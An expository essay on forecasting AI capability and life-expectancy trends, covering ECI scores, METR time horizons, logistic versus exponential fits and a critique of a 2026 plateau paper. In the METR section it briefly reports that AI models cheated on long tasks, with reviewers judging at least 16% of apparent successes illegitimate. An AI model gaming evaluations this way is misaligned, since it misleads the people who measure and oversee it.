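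Projecting this record ten quarters ahead gives a central forecast of 146 and a 90% interval of 114 to 178. The bottom of that interval is impossible because a record cannot fall, so the method is a poor fit for such an uneven series. Taken at face value, though, it gives about a 1 in 8 chance of a score of 167 or more with no change in the trend, which makes two years of uneven progress a poor baseline.

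The best score has risen in every quarter since, which is a better reason to think that something changed, although more frequent releases would also make the series smoother. Analysts can weigh this evidence with formal tests for a break in the trend. Epoch AI puts progress among models without step-by-step reasoning at only 6 points a year, and the last record-holder in that group, GPT-4.5, dates from February 2025. The old trend may have continued for a while among these models after reasoning models had overtaken it.

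The newer trend gives a tighter forecast. Suppose a forecaster had made one at the end of September 2025, when the record stood at 150.3 or 150.0 depending on whether one counts a model released a week later. Using 150.0, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The four quarterly gains since September 2024 were 6.0, 2.0, 2.9 and 2.5 points. Their average is 3.3 and the typical shock is 1.8.
2. Four quarters of average gains add 13 points, for a central forecast of 163.
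3. With m = 4 and τ = 4, the term τ + τ²/m is 8, so the typical error is 1.8 × √8, or 5.2 points.
4. A 90% interval with so few gains needs a multiplier of 2.35, from Student's t distribution. (This replaces the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) in the formula.) The margin is 12 points either way.

The interval runs from 151 to 176, and GPT-6 Astra landed slightly above the middle.

The record up to June 2026 has seven quarterly gains, with an average of 3.7 points and a typical shock of 1.4. It gives these projections:

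| Date | Central forecast | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 177 | 170 to 184 |
| June 2028 | 192 | 180 to 204 |

The same figures put an upper limit on the false-positive rate of the worked forecast, which requires a gain of at least 21 points in both 2027 and 2028. Those gains would total at least 42 points, whereas the trend predicts about 30 over the two years. If the trend holds, the chance of reaching 42 is about 4%, or about 8% if the ECI's shocks are as persistent as those in Farmer and Lafond's data. These are upper limits because the total could reach 42 even if one year's gain were below 21.

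If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the test would detect the change about 98% of the time if shocks stayed the same size. If shocks also doubled, which is plausible because technologies that improve faster tend to have larger ones, the test would detect it about 80% of the time.

### Revisions to the data

These calculations treat past scores as fixed, but the scores can be revised. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI listed them as 162.5 and 161.7. A revision of 1.5 points equals more than five weeks of progress, so anyone comparing a June projection with a September score could mistake the revision for a small acceleration.

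Dates can change as well. Epoch AI's break analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3, about 4 points above the old trend, and dated it to May 2024. The September 2026 edition separates two versions of the model, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. One of the first models to beat the old trend therefore did so four months later than the analysis assumed.

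An undated chart on the website Globaia, based on Epoch AI's data, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 to 174. The 174 might belong to a newer model, but GPT-4 is the same model as in March 2023, so the fall in its score from 126 to 122 must come from a change in the data or the method. The lower score would make the trend before the break steeper, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130 by convention.

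METR's change of tasks had a larger effect. In the earlier figures that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 has a time horizon of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 6 months. METR's January 2026 figures for the same models are 3.5 and 214 minutes, which imply a doubling about every 5 months.

### Choosing the window

The choice of period, which affected the verdict on Anthropic's threshold, makes a large difference to projections too. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Here is what each implies if we start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025:

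| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Reaches a work week (40 hours) | Reaches a work month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | August 2026 | February 2027 |

According to the report that Faisal relayed, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long. It came out in September 2026, within a month of the date projected from the shortest window and nine months before the date projected from the longest. The shortest, most recent window gave the closer date, although METR had replaced its tasks in the meantime. Someone who compared the same model with the 2019 trend could announce an upward break, even though progress had continued at the pace it had held since 2024.

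Error bands usually don't account for the choice of starting year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one trend from 2019 and another from 2023, then resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for each milestone. The paper notes that these bands reflect variation across the selected models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The bands also depend on the starting year. The analysis leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours because METR cannot measure them reliably. This may further bias the projection, since dropping the highest values tends to flatten the fitted line.

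No window is always right. If the rate of progress never changes, the longest record gives the best estimate. In a forecast two years ahead, the slope's contribution to the squared error, τ²/m, falls from 2 with two yearly changes to 0.6 with seven. If the rate has changed, older data pull the estimate towards the old pace. Farmer and Lafond's results favour long windows, but the records they used were mostly for chemicals, energy and other technologies that improve much more slowly than AI.

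Hindcasts can help forecasters choose a slope. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models that month, and say they picked the date because it was close to the worst possible. The size of the error depended on the slope. Someone who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and used the old slope of 8 points a year would have predicted 139 for August 2025, 11 points below GPT-5's score.

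One hindcast from a hand-picked date cannot show how often the method fails. A better test would forecast from every month in the record, using several windows each time, and count how often the outcomes fell inside the intervals. But the ECI has so few years of data that most of those forecasts would overlap and succeed or fail together. A forecaster who has chosen a window in advance can at least check whether a second reasonable window leads to the same conclusion.

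### How long trends last

A prediction interval is only valid if the trend holds, so a forecaster also needs some idea of how likely the trend is to end. Official forecasters have often expected trends to end too soon. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic). The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would slow down, but they continued. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted year after year that additions of solar power would level off, even as they kept growing. Several experts who named a ceiling for life expectancy set it too low.

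But extending the solar trend was risky too. Farmer and Lafond noted that simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied only about 7% of electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so the extrapolation is on course to be far too high. Farmer and Lafond did warn that production strays from exponential growth more than costs do, and that they had no good error estimates for production.

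Other trends did level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each replacing one that was nearing its limits, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the final type of engine, and a smart economist could have seen that nobody would pay for a better one.

Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. Another 20 years at that pace would have taken them to about 600 billion. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached only about 6 billion, because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could cheaply remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after clock speed growth slowed.

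When we understand a process this well, we should use that knowledge. For cases where we don't, Alexander proposes a default based on the trend's age. The rule is easy to derive:

1. Suppose a trend lasts L years in total and we come across it at a random moment. The fraction u of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. The trend's present age is T = u × L.
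3. It ends within s more years if L is less than T + s, which means that u is greater than T/(T + s).
4. The probability of this is 1 − T/(T + s), or s/(T + s).

This assumes we know nothing about how long such trends usually last. Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The median time remaining is another seven years. Alexander says we might expect this "on average", but the mean is infinite under this rule because a few trends last extremely long.

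The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in October 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2017, the transformer architecture behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
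| April 2024, the ECI's change of slope | 2.5 years | 44% | 67% |

Alexander says that we should measure a trend's age from when it last changed shape. For a forecast about the ECI's current slope, that means April 2024, which raises the chance of another change within two years from his 22% to 44%. The 22% fits a vaguer claim, that AI will keep improving dramatically at some rate. The rule doesn't give the direction of the change in either case. The 44% includes upward breaks as well as slowdowns, so it offers little support for predicting a ceiling.

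The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, which is questionable. People tend to ask whether a trend will last when it has just produced something spectacular or has started to falter, and either could make its end more or less likely than the rule implies. In 2004 the rule would have given the 26-year-old trend in clock speeds a 7% chance of ending within two years, just as chip designers were running into the heat problem. One case doesn't refute the rule, since events with a 7% chance do happen. A fair test would need many trends, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and would compare how many of each age ended within a given time with the number the rule predicts.

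Alexander's list cannot provide that test. He calls it a "Hall Of Fame" for trends that people wrongly expected to flatten, so it excludes correct forecasts of flattening. A sceptic could make an equally embarrassing list of failed extrapolations, including those for processor clock speeds. Alexander's list also contains fewer independent cases than the number of failed forecasts suggests. Twenty yearly editions of a report that all underestimate solar power are twenty wrong forecasts about one trend, probably caused by the same mistake.

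## Testing a ceiling by fitting a curve that flattens

Alexander's rule gives the odds that a trend will change soon, but not the value at which it will stop. To estimate that value, forecasters often fit a logistic curve to past data and read off its ceiling. The curve has three unknowns: the ceiling K, the early growth rate r and the date m of the inflection point. A computer tries many combinations and keeps the one whose curve passes closest to the data.

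With perfect data, this would work very early. Three exact measurements would fix the whole curve, as Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, explains, but real measurements scatter around it. If the measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃ are evenly spaced in time, the ceiling follows from

1/K = (1/(y₁ × y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂)

Take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 that stands at 10 in year 0, 18.2 in year 2 and 30.8 in year 4. The formula correctly returns 100. Now suppose the last measurement is slightly wrong:

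| Error in the year-4 measurement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 10% too low | 45 |
| 5% too low | 61 |
| None | 100 |
| 5% too high | 298 |
| 10% too high | None, because growth seems to be speeding up |

More measurements make the answer less fragile, but they help much less than one might expect.

### How small the early bend is

The reason is that a logistic curve barely differs from an exponential until it is well on its way to the ceiling. The size of the difference is easy to derive:

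1. Write u for e^(r(t − m)). The logistic is then y = K × u/(1 + u).
2. Long before the inflection point, u is tiny and 1 + u is almost 1. The curve therefore starts out as the exponential E = K × u.
3. Let p be the fraction of the ceiling that the series has reached, y/K. Then p = u/(1 + u), and 1 − p = 1/(1 + u).
4. Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives y/E = 1/(1 + u), which is 1 − p.

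When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential it followed early on by exactly that fraction. A series at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential, and a series at half its ceiling is 50% below.

The LessWrong post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* treats the logistic as an exponential whose growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. When a series has reached 10% of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 10%, so a doubling time that started at 120 days is still only 133 days. At half the ceiling, it is 240 days.

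Whether the bend is visible depends on the measurement error. If a single measurement is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the bend is only as large as a typical error once p reaches 50%. That much noise is realistic for the newest AI models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of 1.9.

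The table shows the bend as a multiple of the typical error, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. A multiple below about 2 is hard to tell from noise.

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Error of a factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 14.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Averaging measurements of four models near the same level halves the error if the errors are independent. With errors of a factor of two, four models at half the ceiling would show a bend twice the size of the remaining error. At 10% of the ceiling, it would take about 173 models to reach the same ratio. METR's errors aren't fully independent, because a badly timed task shifts the results of every model that attempts it.

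These figures also assume that we know the early exponential, but we have to estimate it from the same data, and the slope of a straight line fitted on a logarithmic axis will change to match much of the bend. A noise-free logistic that has climbed to half its ceiling over 12 doublings of its early exponential still gives a straight-line R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential trend, which shows that horizons have grown enormously and fairly steadily but cannot rule out a nearby ceiling.

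Suppose an analyst has 15 models, evenly spaced over those 12 doublings, and fits both an exponential and a logistic. If the true trend is exponential, noise will bend the points slightly downward about half the time, and the logistic will then fit better and give a finite ceiling. A test that reports a ceiling whenever the logistic fits better therefore has a false-positive rate of about 50%.

The Bayesian information criterion charges the logistic ln(15), or 2.7, for its extra parameter. With 15 points this happens to bring the false-positive rate down to about 5%. The power of the test is then roughly as follows:

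| Fraction of ceiling reached by the newest model | Error of a factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | over 99% | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | over 99% | 74% | 38% |
| 90% | over 99% | 97% | 65% |

Real tests would do a little worse, because this calculation assumes the analyst knows the size of the noise and the exact shape of the bend. Quadrupling the number of models over the same period would raise the 17% to only about 33%.

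*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) comes to a similar conclusion about time series in general. Logistic curves often fit past data well, but they tend to predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. By then the series has passed half its ceiling, so the method becomes reliable only when less than one doubling is left to predict.

### A claimed ceiling in METR's time horizons

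*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

The paper gives the date of the inflection point but not the height of the ceiling. The date still limits the height, because the curve had already passed half its ceiling when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5 was then 137 minutes, and the curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes. The ceiling therefore can't have been much more than twice 137 minutes, or about 5 hours at most.

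METR had reached the opposite conclusion. In the original 2025 time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve and reported in an appendix that its inflection point was far in the future. They took this as evidence against a plateau any time soon. Ge and colleagues object that METR published no figures to support the comparison.

That objection is fair, and METR's conclusion would have been too strong even if it had come with figures. If 15 measurements each have an error of a factor of 1.5 and fall exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic axis, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only ceilings below about 1.6 times the latest value. The best fit can therefore put the inflection point far away even when the ceiling is only two doublings above the latest value.

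The two fits differ partly because Ge and colleagues had newer data, but probably more because of how they measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models almost all the influence. METR's old figure for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes. A curve that predicts twice that adds 29 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5 by only 10% adds 188. The fitted curve will therefore miss the early models by a large percentage if that brings it slightly closer to the recent ones.

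Since September 2024 the horizons in this data set had risen at a fairly steady rate in minutes, as a logistic curve does in its steep middle. Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after the supposed inflection point. A logarithmic scale would have given equal weight to equal percentage errors, and it suits METR's data better because the uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon.

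### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth looked exponential. They split an AI model's ability into a base part, which comes from model size and training data, and a reasoning part, which comes from training the model to work through problems step by step:

horizon = A × base(t) × (1 + B × reasoning(t))

Both base(t) and reasoning(t) are logistic curves, A and B are constants, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the total kept growing because reasoning became the main source of growth just as base ability was nearing its ceiling.

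They support this with a theorem about products of logistic curves, which keep growing until the last component passes its inflection point. But the theorem covers a simpler formula than the one they fitted. On a logarithmic scale, a product's growth rate is the sum of its components' growth rates, and every logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start. A plain product of logistics can therefore only slow down, which doesn't match the faster progress since 2024. The fitted formula can speed up because the factor 1 + B × reasoning(t) stays close to 1 until reasoning models arrive.

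Ge and colleagues compared the mean squared errors of five curves, presumably in squared minutes:

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success or failure on each task | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Success or failure on each task | 512 |
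| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success or failure on each task | 2,875 |

The single logistic seems to fit the data far better than the other curves, but it is the only one that the computer fitted by the same measure the table uses. The best logistic also can never fit the same data worse than the best exponential, because a logistic approaches an exponential as K and m grow very large together.

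The last row shows that we can learn little about the true shape from this table. METR's simple exponential scored 340. The exponential version of the two-part formula becomes a similar simple exponential when B is close to zero, but it scored 2,875 because it was fitted to something else.

Ge and colleagues also measured all the errors in-sample, on the same models they had used for fitting. They acknowledge this and the unequal fitting methods, and blame the small number of models. Even so, they could have fitted the curve to the 12 models released before June 2025 and checked it against the other three.

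### What the later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month, and METR later estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Alexander put the paper first in his list of wrongly predicted plateaus in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Comparing METR's estimate with the paper's forecast requires some care, though, because METR had changed its tasks. It calculated the older series only up to November 2025, so Opus 4.6 has no value on the scale Ge and colleagues used.

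GPT-5's horizon can be used to convert between the two scales. It is 214 minutes on the new tasks, so a ceiling of about twice GPT-5's horizon becomes roughly 7 hours. The table compares this ceiling with a simple exponential. The exponential starts at 293 minutes, METR's corrected value for Claude Opus 4.5, and doubles every 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023.

| Model | Reported horizon | Exponential | Highest plausible logistic ceiling |
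|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 10 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 22 hours | 7 hours |

Opus 4.6 alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the exponential forecast was just as far off and 7 hours lies inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The later models are much stronger evidence against the logistic. It is too low by a factor of more than five for GPT-6 Astra, while the exponential stays within a factor of two of the reported values. METR replaced its tasks again before that last estimate, but the change of tasks would have to account for a more than fivefold gap.

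The models' cheating inflates the newer values somewhat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If a model's true success rate at 16 hours is 42% instead of 50%, its horizon drops to about 12 hours (with a β of 1 in METR's formula), which is still well above 7.

Other evidence also suggests that AI progress did not slow in mid-2025. According to The Indian Express, the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic covers the period since October 2025. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

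The single logistic curve is therefore wrong about both the date and the height of the plateau. The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when GPT-5's 137 minutes, extended at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, would reach about 7 hours. The reasoning curve is about halfway up at that point, so the total could perhaps double again, to around 15 hours on the old tasks or 23 on the new ones. Mythos Preview's lower limit of 16 hours is consistent with that ceiling, but GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is not, if the latest tasks are comparable.

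Defenders of the two-part model could reply that a new breakthrough came along. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless there are further breakthroughs as important as reasoning. This is a sensible view of technology, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can explain continued growth by adding another component afterwards. To test the claim, defenders would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how to recognise one without looking at the horizons.

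They also say that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. The conference version has a much more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract states the same modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

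The paper's modest claim, that exponential forecasts are fragile, has held up better than its title. In January 2026 Cotra noted that the long-run exponential implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster recent progress and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The exponential forecasts were wrong because they predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

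### Other curves that fit the same data

A ceiling also depends on which quantity levels off. Ge and colleagues apply a single logistic curve to the horizon in minutes. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* applies one to an underlying ability score. On that scale, steady progress means the horizon grows exponentially, and a ceiling on ability becomes a ceiling on the logarithm of the horizon.

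The post fits four trends to METR's data up to GPT-5.2 and finds that they describe the data about equally well. But their forecasts for when models reach a horizon of one month (apparently a calendar month of about 720 hours) are very different:

| Trend in ability | Average date of a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
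| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | |

The intervals are wide, but each assumes that its own trend is correct, and none includes the possibility that ability will level off first. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR's data barely changed the date assumed at the start, so they were about as uninformative about an explosion as about a ceiling.

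Task difficulty can also distort the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

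This could create a false ceiling. If ability improves at a constant rate, the horizon will rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then slow down because harder tasks begin there. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to that stretch could mistake the slowdown for the approach to a limit. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Plotting their difficulty scale next to the horizons would help the analyst see whether a bend comes from the tasks.

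### A more reliable procedure

An analyst who suspects a ceiling should start by fitting an exponential and a logistic curve to the same data, on a logarithmic scale and with the same measure of error. The logistic should improve the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameter. If the two curves differ mainly at the last two or three models, the analyst can leave out each of those models in turn to see whether the fit still shows a ceiling.

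The analyst should then report the range of ceilings consistent with the data, not just the best-fitting one. To find this range, the analyst fixes K at a low value, refits r and m, records how well the curve fits, and repeats this for higher values. The range includes every K whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. For early data, it will usually have no upper end.

In the earlier example of 15 points in a perfectly straight line, the ceilings we can rule out depend on the noise. The data rule out ceilings up to about five times the latest value if errors are a factor of 1.1, but only those below about 1.2 times that value if errors are a factor of two. A forecaster who reports "no sign of a ceiling" should therefore say which ceilings the data can rule out.

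The range also has to allow for other S-shaped curves. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, but a Gompertz curve, which flattens more gradually, reaches it at about 37% of its ceiling. If a series passes its inflection point at a value of 100, the logistic curve gives a ceiling of 200 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 270. Past data may not be enough to distinguish the two curves.

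The analyst should next test the curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Because the aim is to predict the future, the held-out data should be the newest models, not a random selection. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares its trends by leaving out individual observations, which is useful for checking the statistical model but provides little evidence about a later plateau. A better test is to compare hindcasts from the logistic and the exponential at several past dates. If a method would have predicted a ceiling in 2023, 2024 and 2025, its prediction of another in 2026 should carry little weight.

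An outside bound can rescue a fit that would otherwise be hopeless. If K is known, the logistic formula can be rearranged into a straight line:

ln(y / (K − y)) = r × (t − m)

That leaves only r and m to estimate. In the earlier example, a faulty answer key caps benchmark scores at 92%, so K is 92%. If the best score rises from 23% to 46% in a year, y/(K − y) triples from 1/3 to 1. If it keeps tripling each year, it reaches 3 after another year, which means a score of 69%, and 9 the year after, or about 83%. Because the answer key fixes the ceiling, the forecast can be wrong only about the pace.

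The bound has to apply to the quantity in the forecast. The 92% applies only to scores on that benchmark, and the 16-hour limit applied only to METR's old tasks. Nobody has derived a maximum for the time horizon itself. Limits on computing power, training data or electricity could slow its growth, but turning them into a value of K requires a model of how each one affects capability.

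## Testing a ceiling from records: the case of human longevity

Experts have been naming ceilings for human longevity since at least 1928, so we can check how many of those ceilings held. The debate concerns two records, the highest average life expectancy of any country and the longest life of any individual. Even if nobody could live past 115, a country's average could still rise from 85 to 100 as more people came close to that limit.

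### The highest national life expectancy

Life expectancy usually means the average age at which people would die if this year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, traced the highest female life expectancy of any country from 1840 onwards. The record rose from a little over 45 years for Swedish women in 1840 to almost 85 for Japanese women in 2000. A straight line rising by 0.243 years (about three months) per year fits the series with an r² of 0.992.

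Record life expectancy has repeatedly passed published ceilings. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach without radical innovations, and from those rates calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without major breakthroughs against ageing. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that the ceilings published between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded an average of five years after publication.

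That average slightly understates how long ceilings last, because it leaves out some newer ones that were still unbroken in 2002. A fairer count would include each of these as having lasted at least until then.

The rise in life expectancy is also less linear than it looks. The demographers Vallin and Meslé, in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, argue that the pace changed whenever the main source of progress changed. It was faster while countries were defeating infectious diseases and slower once most of the gains came from treating heart disease. They also doubt some of the early data. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, explain that Norway registered deaths incompletely before 1860 and that New Zealand's settlers were a small and unusually healthy group. The New Zealand figure that already exceeded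 Dublin's ceiling when he published it is among these doubtful data, so his ceiling may have lasted slightly longer than the usual story suggests.

Leaving out the doubtful data and starting in 1870, Spijker and colleagues give these tentative slopes for the female record:

| Period | Gain in years per year |
|---|---|
| 1870 to 1960 | 0.31 |
| 1960 to 2009 | 0.23 |
| 2009 to 2019 | 0.15 |

As with METR's exponential trend, the high r² does not rule out such changes. A straight line fitted to a noise-free series that rose by 0.31 a year until 1960 and by 0.23 a year from then until 2009 would still have an r² of 0.996.

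By 2019 the record was about 87, while the old trend line would have put it at about 90. Official forecasters made a larger mistake in the other direction. In 1997 the Japanese government predicted that life expectancy for men and women together would be 82.95 in 2050, but Japan reached about 84.5 some three decades before then.

### Why the gains slowed

Saving a child adds far more to average life expectancy than saving an old person. If one newborn in 100 would have died and instead lives another 80 years, the average rises by 0.8 years, compared with only 0.07 if one 85-year-old in 100 lives another seven years. Rich countries have already prevented most child deaths, and because a death rate cannot fall below zero, they have little left to gain by preventing more of them.

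In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) measured gains in life expectancy by cohort, meaning people born in the same year. Among 23 rich countries, the highest cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. Many people born later are still alive, so the researchers used six methods to forecast their remaining years. For birth years 1939 to 2000, the forecast gains were only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but none of the forecasts has any cohort up to 2000 reaching that average.

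A forecast of slower progress could come from pessimistic methods, so Andrade and colleagues ran a hindcast. They used five of the methods to forecast life expectancy for the cohorts born from 1919 to 1938, for whom it was already known. Forecasts from the widely used Lee–Carter method were 2.37 years too low on average. Its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts were 3.01 years below the old trend, so its past bias could explain 79% of that gap. The most accurate method missed by only 0.36 years in the hindcast, but its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts were still 2.75 years below the old trend, so bias could explain only 13% of that gap.

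The breakdown by age is stronger evidence because it depends less on forecasts. In Switzerland, often the leading country, smaller gains among children under five account for 54% of the slowdown, and smaller gains at all ages up to 20 account for 70%. Every cohort in the study has already lived through those ages. When Andrade and colleagues assumed that future death rates would improve twice as fast as forecast, the average Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 for earlier cohorts.

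Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They define radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, according to Peter Attia MD's *lifespan extension*. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, they expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

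A rough calculation shows how much death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach 100:

1. An adult's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age.
2. Halving the death rate at every age therefore gives people the risks of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years to life expectancy.
3. Going from 87 to 100 takes 13/8, or about 1.6, halvings. Death rates at every age would have to fall by about two-thirds.
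4. To gain 0.3 years every year, countries would have to cut death rates by about 2.6% a year, at every adult age, for as long as the trend is to last.

In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky says his team's original analysis found that curing the diseases of ageing would not reduce death rates enough to raise life expectancy to 100. Treatments that slow ageing itself might reduce them enough, and some forecasts that AI will extend life depend on this.

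This kind of calculation is a good check on a smooth extrapolation because it shows how far death rates would have to fall for the trend to continue. But it can't establish a ceiling unless we also know which reductions are impossible. Dublin also started from the death rates that seemed achievable in his day, and his ceiling was too low. Oeppen and Vaupel made the same criticism of Olshansky's earlier work.

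Oeppen and Vaupel argued that the record would be slowing down if life expectancy were near a maximum, and that it wasn't, but it now is. Growth must slow as the record nears a ceiling, but a slowdown doesn't show that a ceiling is near. If the record keeps rising by 0.15 years a year, it will reach 99 in 2100. If the slope keeps shrinking as it did between the last two periods in the table, the record will stop rising around 2070, at about 91. We can't tell which is more likely from ten years of data at the latest slope, and Spijker and colleagues themselves see no evidence that the record has reached a limit.

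### The longest individual life

Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, studied 534 deaths of supercentenarians, people who had lived to at least 110, in France, Japan, the UK and the US. Using data from the International Database on Longevity, they plotted the oldest age at death in each year from 1968 to 2006. These maximum ages seemed to level off around 1995, so they split the series there and fitted a line to each part. The yearly maximum rose by 0.15 years per year before 1995 (p = 0.0007) and fell by 0.28 years per year afterwards (p = 0.27). They concluded that the yearly maximum had reached a plateau of 114.9 years (95% interval 113.1 to 116.7).

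The p-value of 0.27 means that the later decline could easily be noise, but it doesn't show that the rise had stopped. The slope and p-value together imply a 95% interval from about −0.80 to +0.25 years per year, which includes the old rate of +0.15. If the old rate had continued, 12 yearly values this noisy would have shown a statistically significant rise only about 9% of the time. Comparing the two slopes gives a p-value of about 0.1, even if we pretend that Dong and colleagues had chosen 1995 before looking at the data. Picking the date afterwards makes false positives more common, which is why there are special tests for a break at an unknown date.

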